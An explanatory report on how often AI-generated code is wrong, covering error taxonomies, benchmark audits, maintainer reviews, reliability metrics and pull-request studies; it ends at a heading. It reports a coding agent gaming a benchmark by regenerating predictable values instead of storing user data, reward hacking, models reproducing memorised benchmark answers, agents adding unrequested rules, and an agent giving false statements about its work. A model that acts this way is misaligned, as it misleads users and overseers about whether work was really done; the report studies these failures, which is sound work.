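# Errors in AI-generated code: how often they occur, why they persist and how to keep them from users

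## What counts as an error, and how generated code reaches a user

In AI code generation, a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes computer programs from requests in ordinary language. When GitHub released its assistant Copilot in 2021, the typical product completed the line a programmer was typing. Current products take on a whole task and return a changed program. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents used or planned to use such tools and 33% trusted the accuracy of the output (cited in Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026, *From Prompting to Verification*).

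*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review of 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records, starts from the observation that people evaluate coding agents as models but deploy them as systems. A code-generation system is the model plus the instructions, tools, tests, reviewers and release steps that turn a request into delivered code. Two companies using the same model can therefore ship very different numbers of mistakes.

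### From a request to a release

Suppose the owner of a small online shop types "let customers ask for a refund from their order page". That sentence is a small part of what the model receives. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding product, assembles the full text, called the prompt. The software around the model combines standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which files the model may change and a description of the folder it is working in, then adds the owner's sentence at the end.

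The software then cuts the prompt into tokens, which are numbered fragments of text, and the model produces its reply one token at a time. The software usually picks each token at random, weighted by probabilities the model computes, so the same request can yield a correct refund page on one run and a faulty one on the next. Even a single, fixed request therefore has an error rate.

The model's reply is either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as opening a file or running a command. The software carries out any tool request, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. A coding agent is a model that works this way, reading and editing files and running commands until it judges the task done. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for the request "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for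 the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again.

A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and each one lengthens the prompt. Every model can take in only so much text, so near that limit the software replaces the history with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens. If the shop owner mentioned at the start that gift cards are never refundable, that rule could be gone by the time the agent writes the code that depends on it.

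The loop ends when the model replies with a message and no tool request. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the model stops when it judges that it has finished or needs more information, and the result is something the agent "believes works". Nothing outside the model has to confirm that the code works, so a model's report that it is done is a prediction.

In a software company, the change then becomes a pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase that somebody reviews before merging. Automatic checks first build the program, run its tests and often apply static analysis, which inspects code for known faults without running it. A colleague then reads the change, sometimes with a second model as an extra reviewer, and merges it. The company can release it to everyone at once or gradually. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) recommend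 starting with replays and simulations, then running the new code on a copy of live traffic without showing users its output, then releasing it to a small group and finally to everyone.

Mistakes get harder to undo as code moves toward users. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so the user can restore it, but there is no such copy for actions on databases or other remote systems. If the new page has sent a refund to the wrong customer, restoring the old file does not recover the money.

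### Error, and the terms for counting errors

In this report, an error is any way in which delivered code fails to do what its user needs, including security flaws. Engineers of dependable computers use the word more narrowly. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between a fault (the cause), an error (the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure) and a failure (the moment when the service becomes incorrect). That distinction helps when diagnosing a breakdown, but for judging a code-generation system it is simpler to use one word for both the mistake and its effect.

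The two usages agree that code can meet its specification and still be wrong. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a system does what its specification says but the specification did not describe what the system was for. A specification is a statement, in prose, examples, tests or logic, of what the code must do. The shop owner's ten words are a poor specification, and if the code does what she typed but not what she needed, that is an error.

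The generation error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong when the model returns them, before any further checks. A coding agent returns its output with its final message, so the rate already reflects any tests the agent ran while working.

A check's detection rate is the share of errors reaching it that it catches. This rate depends on the errors as much as on the check. For example, the software that builds a program catches misspelt keywords but not a mistaken refund rule. A false alarm is correct code that a check rejects. Any assessment of a check should include both its detection rate and its false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but also rejects all the correct code.

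An escaped error passes every check and reaches users. Krentsel and colleagues use a similar term, "false acceptance", for code that passes its evaluation but would violate what people want under some condition it could meet in use. If that condition never arises, the flaw harms nobody. Code can also be right at release and go wrong later. Their example is a program for graphics chips that runs well until a driver update leaves it with too little memory. Any count of escaped errors therefore depends on how long someone watches the code and whether they include flaws that have not yet caused harm.

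### The kinds of error

*AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) collects mistakes that developers blamed on AI tools and sorts them into 87 types.

Some code does not compile, meaning the computer cannot translate it into a form that can run. For example, Google's Gemini wrote `__global` instead of the required keyword `__global__` in code for Nvidia's graphics chips. These errors are irritating but easy to catch, because they show up the first time someone tries to build the program.

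A similar error is calling something that does not exist. In one conversation, ChatGPT used a function named `getElement` on a type of data that has no such function. When the developer reported the problem, ChatGPT offered replacements that also failed, and a few exchanges later it repeated a version of the original mistake. Such a call usually just stops the program with an error message, but an invented software package is more dangerous because attackers can register its name.

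Wrong behaviour is harder to see. Copilot sorted a polling program's options alphabetically, "for no reason" according to the developer's note on the fix. In another project it updated a security library to the right version but filled in an invalid checksum, the string a script compares with a download to check that the file is genuine. The script would have downloaded the correct library and then rejected it.

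Code can also meet the request as written but behave in a way the user did not intend. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that files each value under a name. The result was about six times faster and passed every correctness test. It did so by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values on demand instead of storing what the user had supplied. No one had written down the requirement to store the user's data, and the authors admit that they had not thought to do so.

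Sometimes people learn what they want only by watching the software run. The same authors give the example of someone who realizes that refunds need human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. When a request leaves something out, an agent can also add a rule of its own, such as dropping duplicate refund requests without notice. That rule could drop a valid request when a customer returns two identical pairs of shoes. Tufano and colleagues identified a clear cause for 186 problems and traced 70 of them to the request, which was nearly always incomplete or ambiguous.

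A program with a security flaw still works for honest users but lets a dishonest one do something they shouldn't be able to. For example, the refund page might display any order whose number appears in the web address. Customers who follow the link see the right order, but a customer who changes one digit sees a stranger's name and purchases.

Finally, some code works but is hard to maintain. In one conversation, the model rebuilt a `PromptDescriptorViewer` component that already existed elsewhere in the project. Someone who later fixes a bug in one copy will probably leave it in the other. Such code counts as an error if the user needs software that can be changed later, as most users of long-lived software do.

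### What the 87 types can and cannot tell

Tufano and colleagues built their taxonomy from three sources. They searched public activity from January 2022 to October 2025 on GitHub, a site where many programmers store and share code, for commits (saved changes with a short note) with notes such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". They inspected the 914 matches by hand and kept 230. The rest had disappeared, were duplicates, or were something else, such as fixes for bugs that an AI tool had found. From those 230, they identified 51 types of error.

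Next they analysed 299 conversations between developers and ChatGPT, selected because they contained code and an apology from the model, and added 25 types. Interviews with 20 people who use AI coding tools (17 practitioners and three researchers) supplied the last 11. Fifty of the 87 types do not appear in any of the five earlier taxonomies they used for comparison, all of which relied on models solving set exercises.

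The types fall into eight categories. Functional correctness, roughly the wrong behaviour described above, accounts for 39% of the cases, build failures for about a quarter and poor maintainability for 12%. The rest involve user interface, configuration, testing, performance and documentation.

These figures include only errors that somebody noticed and, in the commits, also blamed on AI in writing, so they don't show how likely a piece of generated code is to have a given problem. This selection has a large effect. Fundamentally wrong algorithms turned up 54 times in the conversations and seven times in the commits, probably, the authors suggest, because developers rarely commit code whose overall logic is visibly wrong. None of the eight headings is for security, I would guess for a similar reason, since a security hole goes unnoticed until someone looks for it.

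The collection is also becoming dated, since its commits stop in October 2025. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that as models get stronger, low-level bugs decline and mistakes of logic and meaning become more prominent. Coding agents also tend to build the program before handing it over, so build failures probably make up less than a quarter now. The finer categories also call for some caution, because two readers working separately gave exactly the same labels to 40% of commits and agreed on at least the broad category for 65%.

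### Error-minimising design

Error-minimising design means treating the model as a part that can make mistakes and arranging the whole system so that as few errors as possible reach users for a given budget. A better model helps because the checks then have fewer errors to catch.

The idea is much older than AI coding. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) asked how to build a dependable machine from parts that sometimes fail. He treated error as "an essential part of the process", something to plan for from the start. His simplest construction feeds the same input to three identical machines and takes the majority answer. The part that counts the votes can also fail, and he showed that the scheme stops helping once the basic parts fail about one time in six.

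His proof also assumed that the parts fail independently. Von Neumann chose that assumption for simplicity and said that a model with linked failures would be "a good deal more realistic". The assumption is doubtful for generated code, because three attempts at the refund page by the same model, from the same ten words, may well share the same misreading, and then the majority is wrong. Krentsel and colleagues similarly point out that extra reviewing agents working from the same incomplete requirements judge the code on the same premises. How much a series of checks achieves depends heavily on whether they miss the same errors.

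Reliability engineering has other methods besides voting. Avižienis and colleagues list four ways to deal with faults: preventing, removing, tolerating and forecasting them. For generated code, a clearer specification prevents errors, and tests, reviews and formal verification (a machine-checked proof that code meets a specification written in logic) remove them. Releasing the code in stages, with a way to roll it back, makes the remaining errors tolerable. Measuring error rates is a form of forecasting, and builders can use the results to decide what to work on next.

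### Users who can read the code and users who cannot

A programmer can open the refund code and look for the missing rule, but the shop owner can only click the button and see what happens. Programmers call her way of working "vibe coding", which means asking for software in plain language, judging it mainly by running it, and asking again when it fails.

Fawzy and colleagues surveyed 162 people who work this way, 54 each of non-developers, novices and professionals. All three groups generally found the code useful for quick prototypes but often flawed, and liable to look right despite hidden problems. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only people who reported never checking were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely to ask the model again instead of debugging, and to give up because they could not understand the code. These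 habits are self-reported, so the real gap could be wider or narrower. After the researchers accounted for how much each person used AI tools and how much they coded without them, being a non-developer, novice or professional no longer predicted any of these habits. People who spent more hours coding without AI reported more checking.

In an extreme case described in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), a user pasted 31 error messages in a row back into the tool. But people without training sometimes succeed. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a woman with no programming background who built an app for managing school trips. She wrote a specification, tested the result and got the bugs corrected, although the tool was still making significant mistakes. This is a single case, and she had completed an online course on Google's AI tools.

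Being able to read code doesn't guarantee that someone will catch its errors either. Nineteen of the 20 people whom Tufano and colleagues interviewed mentioned subtle bugs that are hard to spot by inspection, and all 20 combined several kinds of checking. Still, a system built for programmers can pass on a doubtful change with a warning and rely on the reader as one more check. A warning about line 212 would help the shop owner very little. The order page that leaks strangers' purchases would pass every test she could think of, so the system has to catch the error before she sees the page or limit what the page can do once it is live.

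## Measuring how often generated code is wrong

A builder who wants fewer errors to reach users has to know how many the model makes and how many each check catches. The builder can measure this by giving the system a few hundred tasks and counting the failures, but grading the code is hard because the person or program judging it can also be mistaken.

### Grading by hidden tests

Most coding benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) grade with tests hidden from whoever wrote the code. SWE-bench, released in 2023, is among the most widely used. It uses problem reports that programmers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Some of the hidden tests failed on the old code and should pass if the fix works. Others already passed and should still pass, which checks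 that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

Grading this way is cheap, and anyone can repeat it, but it goes wrong in two directions. If the tests check too little, wrong code passes, as the fast key-value store that never stored the user's data did. If the tests demand something the request never mentioned, right code fails. Hidden tests are a check like any other, with a detection rate and false alarms, and both distort the result. If $e$ is the true share of wrong outputs, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the share of correct code that the tests reject, then the share of outputs that fail the tests is

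$$m = e\,d + (1-e)\,f$$

Suppose a model gets 30% of its outputs wrong, and the tests catch 80% of the wrong ones and reject 10% of the right ones. The measured failure rate is 24% + 7% = 31%, which is close to the true rate only because the missed errors and the false alarms happen to nearly cancel. If a better model gets only 5% wrong, its measured failure rate on the same tests is 4% + 9.5% = 13.5%, nearly three times the true rate. The better model writes more correct code that the tests can wrongly reject, so false alarms make up about 70% of its measured failures, compared with 23% for the weaker model.

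### Two audits by OpenAI

SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned-up set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI published in 2024 after experts reviewed 1,699 of them. The top score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, so OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%).

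In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required code to match details of how the programmer had written the original fix. One task was to change a tool that draws diagrams of programs. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a model that solves the problem with a function of another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one human fix dealt with three separate problems in a mathematical function, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

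Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved fairly, a flawless model would score about 84%, barely above the record. Treating the remaining 19% as the best model's error rate would therefore count many broken tasks as model errors. The audit covered only tasks that a strong model tended to fail, so it provides little evidence about tests that are too lax and pass wrong code.

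OpenAI found a second problem, which pushes scores up. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, and some of the answers were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that isn't in the description, and the model's reasoning mentioned that the project had added such a parameter around that version. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and the human fix for one task from its identification number alone. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks and seemed less affected by memorised answers.

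The best models' score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter used the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts to pick out 286 suspicious tasks, which went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents examined each task in its original project, running tests and reading nearby code, and a researcher made the final judgement. That review marked 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers looked at each task and marked 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation of the benchmark.

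The reviewers sorted the faults into overly strict tests, prompts that omit what the tests require, prompts that point toward the wrong behaviour, and tests that cover too little of the requested feature. The two reviews differed most on low coverage, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. A missing test is probably harder to notice than one that fails for a trivial reason.

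If a model passes 80.3% of the tasks and at least 27.4% are broken, then at least 7.7% of the tasks are both broken and passed. The model would have passed some of these because the tests were weak, and others through lucky guesses about unstated requirements. Subtracting 80.3% from 100% therefore does not give its error rate. The tasks stayed the same over the eight months, though, so faults in them can't explain the rise, and the models clearly got much better.

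### Asking the people who maintain the code

Another way to grade generated code is to have a project's maintainers review it. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 tasks. Five models wrote the code, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each pull request. They either accepted each one or asked for changes, and gave their main reason.

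Maintainers disagree with each other and with their own past decisions, so the researchers also mixed in 47 of the original human changes, all of which the projects had merged years before. The reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the hidden-test score, compared with 34.9 points without it. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests. Some of those changes were correct but badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not solve the reported problem. Much of the improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 consisted of milder faults replacing worse ones. GPT-5 was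 noticeably weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality.

Whether a rejection for style counts as an error depends on the user. Volunteers who will maintain a project for another decade need readable code, but the shop owner with her refund page may not care. If "wrong" means that the software misbehaves, the gap is therefore an upper estimate of how many wrong changes passed the tests.

The 68% is also uncertain. It is based on only 47 human changes, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins leave this out. The reviewers may have recognised some of the old fixes, and they worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on. METR also found weak signs that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but most of that difference disappears when counting only the models that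 led at their release.

METR limits its conclusions because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would revise the change after the first review. Better instructions might also resolve many of the complaints about quality. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, more than a year ago, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown.

METR also asked its maintainers about 31 changes that had failed the hidden tests, covering 27 tasks, and found that the tests had rejected a valid change in only one of the 27. This is compatible with OpenAI's first audit, which found faulty tests in 82 of 500 tasks, because a model's change can be wrong even when the task's tests are faulty, and one case in 27 is consistent with a true rate as high as 19%. Still, the way to measure how many correct answers a benchmark rejects is to examine the rejected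 answers, which few people have done so far.

### Average success and consistency

A system can solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Researchers use two measures to describe repeated attempts. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

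$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad \text{pass}^\wedge k = p^k$$

If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in three is 99.9%, and the chance of three successes in a row is 72.9%. The same system can look nearly perfect or rather unreliable depending on which number its seller quotes. A high chance of at least one success (pass@k) is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. The 72.9% figure is the relevant one for the shop owner when she asks for three changes to her site and accepts each one as it comes.

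Both calculations assume that every task is equally hard for the system. If it instead always solved nine tasks out of ten and never solved the tenth, its average would still be 90%, but pass@3 and pass^3 would also be 90%, because trying again would never help. Real systems are somewhere in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

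Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turn this into a single score, called outcome consistency. They run each task several times, and a task that succeeds in a share $\hat{p}$ of its runs scores

$$(2\hat{p}-1)^2$$

The system's consistency is the average of these scores over all the tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, one that succeeds nine times in ten contributes 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time contributes 0. Consistency is therefore separate from accuracy, so a system that fails every task every time is perfectly consistent. The score is also slightly too high when each task has few runs. With five runs per task, a system that had an even chance of success on every run would average about 0.2 instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly.

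The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks: GAIA, which has 165 tasks for a general assistant, and τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer service for an airline. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted each task five times. Where the model allowed it, they turned off random token selection, but the results still varied between runs because small differences in how servers process the calculations can change a model's output.

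Accuracy rose a lot over those 24 months, but overall reliability, which combines consistency with two other measures, rose only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Rewording the request could also change the result. Rabanser and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each instruction, differing about as much as "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", and some models did worse with these than with deliberately broken tools.

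Neither benchmark tests code writing, and the team tried only one agent setup on each, so the result is more a warning about code-generation systems than a measurement of them. Near-perfect accuracy would make a system consistent, since one that is right 99% of the time on every task has a consistency of at least 0.96. But no system in the study was that accurate yet, and builders have to decide what to ship in the meantime.

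### Time horizons

An error rate also depends on how hard the tasks are, which METR's time horizon takes into account. METR measures or estimates how long a skilled human takes to do each task, then works out the task length at which a given model's chance of success drops to some level. The 50% horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. These lengths are human working times, and the model itself usually takes much less time.

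In METR's statistical model, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is $1/(1+(t/h)^\beta)$. Here $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is a slope that describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Take a horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 1. At 80% success the bracket is 1/4, so the horizon is 2.5 hours. At 99% the bracket is 1/99 and the horizon is about six minutes. A system that can manage a long day's work half the time can, on this model, be trusted 99% of the time only with a job the length of a coffee break. The slope makes an enormous difference, as the same 10-hour system shows with three different slopes:

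| Success rate | Slope 0.6 | Slope 1 | Slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour | 2.5 hours | 5 hours |
| 95% | 4 minutes | 32 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| 99% | 17 seconds | 6 minutes | 1 hour |

METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, put its 50% horizon at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at a little over one hour, which implies a slope of roughly 0.6.

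A builder of dependable software would want the bottom row, the 99% horizon, but METR does not publish it. Measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. The result would also be very sensitive to a few broken tasks and to the choice of curve. METR tested the effect of the curve by altering the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only make the model look better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, because a few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the whole curve.

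Even the 50% time horizons are imprecise. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The estimates also depend on uncertain human completion times. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for a systematic error in those times, the horizons moved by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time moved by less than 10%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between two and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

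By spring 2026 METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. On 20 November it released an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did much worse on the judgement tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

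A program can check the answers to the week-long tasks, but much real work can't be checked that way. Two days before METR's update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave figures for the company's staff and agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, without help, the agents finished 46% of real research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six current models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

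*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's internal figures with an extrapolation of METR's chart. At 80% success, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for the leading models in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which must therefore be about 12 minutes. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes is still compatible with a 50% horizon of two hours, if the slope is 0.6. Naam's 26.7 hours is also converted from a general index of ability rather than measured by METR, and some real tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would lower the 80% figure. Even allowing generously for these points, a published horizon is a poor guide to how often a system will fail in a real workplace.

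### Measuring one's own system

Anyone who builds or evaluates a code-generation system therefore needs to measure its error rate themselves. The first step is to draw tasks at random from real user requests, keeping the original wording. If the shop owner's ten words are typical, a test set of carefully written specifications will underestimate the error rate. The tasks should stay private so that no model can be trained on them.

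Each task needs hidden tests, and those tests need to be checked. They should accept a correct solution and a second one that someone wrote independently, which would have exposed the `get_annotation` problem. They should reject the unchanged program and a few plausible wrong answers. For the refund page, the wrong answers might be a version that refunds gift cards and one that shows other people's orders.

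The next step is to run the complete system on every task, with its usual instructions, tools and checks, starting each run from a clean copy of the project. Three to five runs per task show which tasks the system solves every time, sometimes or never. Recording whether each output is wrong when the model produces it gives the generation error rate. Recording it again after the last check gives the share of those errors that get past the checks.

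Then experts should read a random sample of the outputs without knowing which ones passed. Suppose 1,000 outputs go through the tests and 150 fail. The experts read some from each group and judge that 60% of the failures and 4% of the passes are wrong. That makes 90 wrong outputs among the failures and 34 among the passes, so the true error rate is about 12.4%, compared with the 15% failure rate on the tests. The tests therefore caught 90 of the 124 wrong outputs, or 73%, and rejected 60 of the 876 correct ones. Including some human-written code, as METR did, shows how often the experts reject work that was fine. The experts should also check how the passing code passed. METR's reviewers look for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the grader without doing the task.

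The sample size needed depends on the error rate being claimed. About 300 trials without an error are enough to show that the rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 error-free trials in a row would be $0.99^{300}$, or just under 5%, so such a run is good evidence that the rate is lower. In general, $n$ error-free trials show with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly $3/n$, so showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one of the 300 trials has an error, supporting the 1% claim takes about 475 trials in total, with no further errors.

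Repeated runs of one task do not count as separate trials. Sixty tasks run five times each make 300 runs, but if a task that fails once tends to fail every time, those runs carry little more information than 60 trials. Even if all of them pass, they show only that the error rate is below 5%. For this purpose it is better to spend money on more tasks than on more runs. If the grader catches only 80% of errors, passing 300 separate tasks shows only that the true rate is below about 1.25%. If the grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct code, even a flawless system has only about one chance in 400 of passing all 300, so somebody has to examine every failure by hand.

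Comparing two versions of a system takes far more data than most people expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the error rate from 10% to 8%, a builder would need about 3,200 tasks for each version, although running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number. After any change to the model, the instructions or the tools, the old error rate no longer applies.

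## Error rates in real projects

Real projects have no standard tasks with graded answers, so researchers have to count errors from the traces they leave. If an agent corrects its own mistake while working, the only trace is in the session transcript. A mistake that a reviewer catches shows up in the pull request discussion. An error that gets past review shows up only if someone later fixes it.

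### Errors the agent fixes itself

*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) uses transcripts of Claude writing an entire program, which works out the format of the messages that Apple's software exchanges. The program has 21,000 lines of code and about as many lines of tests. It took several weeks and 678 instructions from Claude's user, who wrote none of the code.

Leith found that 15 of 105 steps in which Claude wrote code (14.3%) contained an error that Claude fixed before saving the change. To find these errors, Leith searched the transcripts for tests that failed and then passed after an edit. Claude sometimes broke the code on purpose to see whether the tests would fail, so an AI model classified the cause of each failure, and a human checked every case it labelled as an error.

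Only four of those 15 errors were in the program itself. Eight were in newly written tests, and three were in old tests that Claude had forgotten to update after a correct change. In those 11 cases, the code was right. An agent that trusts its tests too readily could break correct code to make a faulty test pass.

Four errors in 105 steps is 3.8%, but with so few steps the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 9.4%. The count includes only errors that Claude's own tests caught. If Claude misunderstood what the program should do, it probably built the same misunderstanding into the tests, and the tests passed. The figure also comes from a single project with incomplete records, since Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. There is no comparable figure for human programmers, because the mistakes they make before saving their work usually leave no record.

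Leith also checked what Claude told the user. Two AI models from competing companies scored about 3,900 statements against the code and the project's later history, and a human checked 400 of the verdicts. Claude was right on 94.3% of simple facts, such as how many tests had passed, 91.1% of explanations of how the code worked and 89.3% of diagnoses of a problem. In one wrong diagnosis, Claude told the user that a missing file was in a separate area that the user's machine could not access. The file had never existed, because every attempt to create it had failed without a warning.

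Proposed design fixes had the lowest accuracy, 79.4%, but that figure includes 107 proposals counted as wrong because the user did not adopt them. Without those proposals, accuracy is 93.4%. Even excluding design fixes, 23% of replies had at least one false statement, because most replies contain several statements.

### Tasks finished without help

OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

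The kind of task mattered more than its length. Between August and mid-October, agents completed 79% of the work of watching training runs for problems without a person stepping in, but only 25% of the work of writing code that runs finished models. Udinmwen gives a 75% failure rate for such code by subtracting that 25% from 100%, which wrongly counts tasks that agents finished after a person stepped in as failures.

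In a September report, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. If that still held in October, the 35% that agents finished alone would mean that over 70% succeeded with or without help. The people who intervened worked at an AI company and can tell when an agent is going wrong.

For the September figures, an AI model judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with an unclear outcome. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the doubling since March may not be purely a gain in ability. A task can also count as finished when the code contains an error that nobody has noticed.

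### What happens at review

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid et al., 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub, in projects that at least 100 people had bookmarked. Maintainers merged 71.5% of them, including 84% of changes to documentation, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of attempts to make a program faster. The share merged ranged from 83% for Codex to 43% for Copilot.

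Many of the other 28.5% failed for reasons unrelated to the code, so that figure is not an error rate. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected pull requests and could still open 562. No human had engaged with 228 of them, and another 142 duplicated work in another pull request. Only 133, about a quarter, had failed because of the code, mostly by breaking the project's automatic checks. Reviewers had called the code incorrect or incomplete in 34 cases.

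*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes two Codex changes to a project called Kiln that show how much the outcome can depend on the task. One adjusted the configuration of some tests, and the maintainers merged it within about a day. The other, a larger feature, stayed open for about five weeks. The developer wrote that "Codex did a decent job, but I had to fix a lot", and closed it unfinished.

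Large changes also wait longer for a reviewer. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that a pull request from Claude Code typically waited 12.6 hours for its first human review, against one to four hours for the other agents. Claude Code's changes had a median length of 495 lines, and no other agent's median was above 96. Copilot's pull requests received the most human reviews, an average of 3.6 each. These figures cover only pull requests with a recorded review, about half of Copilot's and one in 20 of Codex's. Many Codex changes were probably merged without anyone looking at them except the person who requested them.

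The comparison least favorable to AI-generated code comes from CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025). The company examined 470 open-source pull requests and found an average of 10.83 issues in the AI-assisted ones and 6.45 in the human ones. Logic errors were 75% more common in the AI-assisted group, and readability problems were more than three times as common.

CodeRabbit sells AI code review and recommends its own product at the end of the report, so it gains from finding many problems in AI code. It also could not confirm who had written the code, so it compared 320 pull requests that showed signs of AI with 150 that showed none. Some of the 150 probably also contained AI code, which would make the true gap wider. But the count is per pull request, so if the AI changes were longer, their length would explain some of the gap.

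### Reverts and repairs after merging

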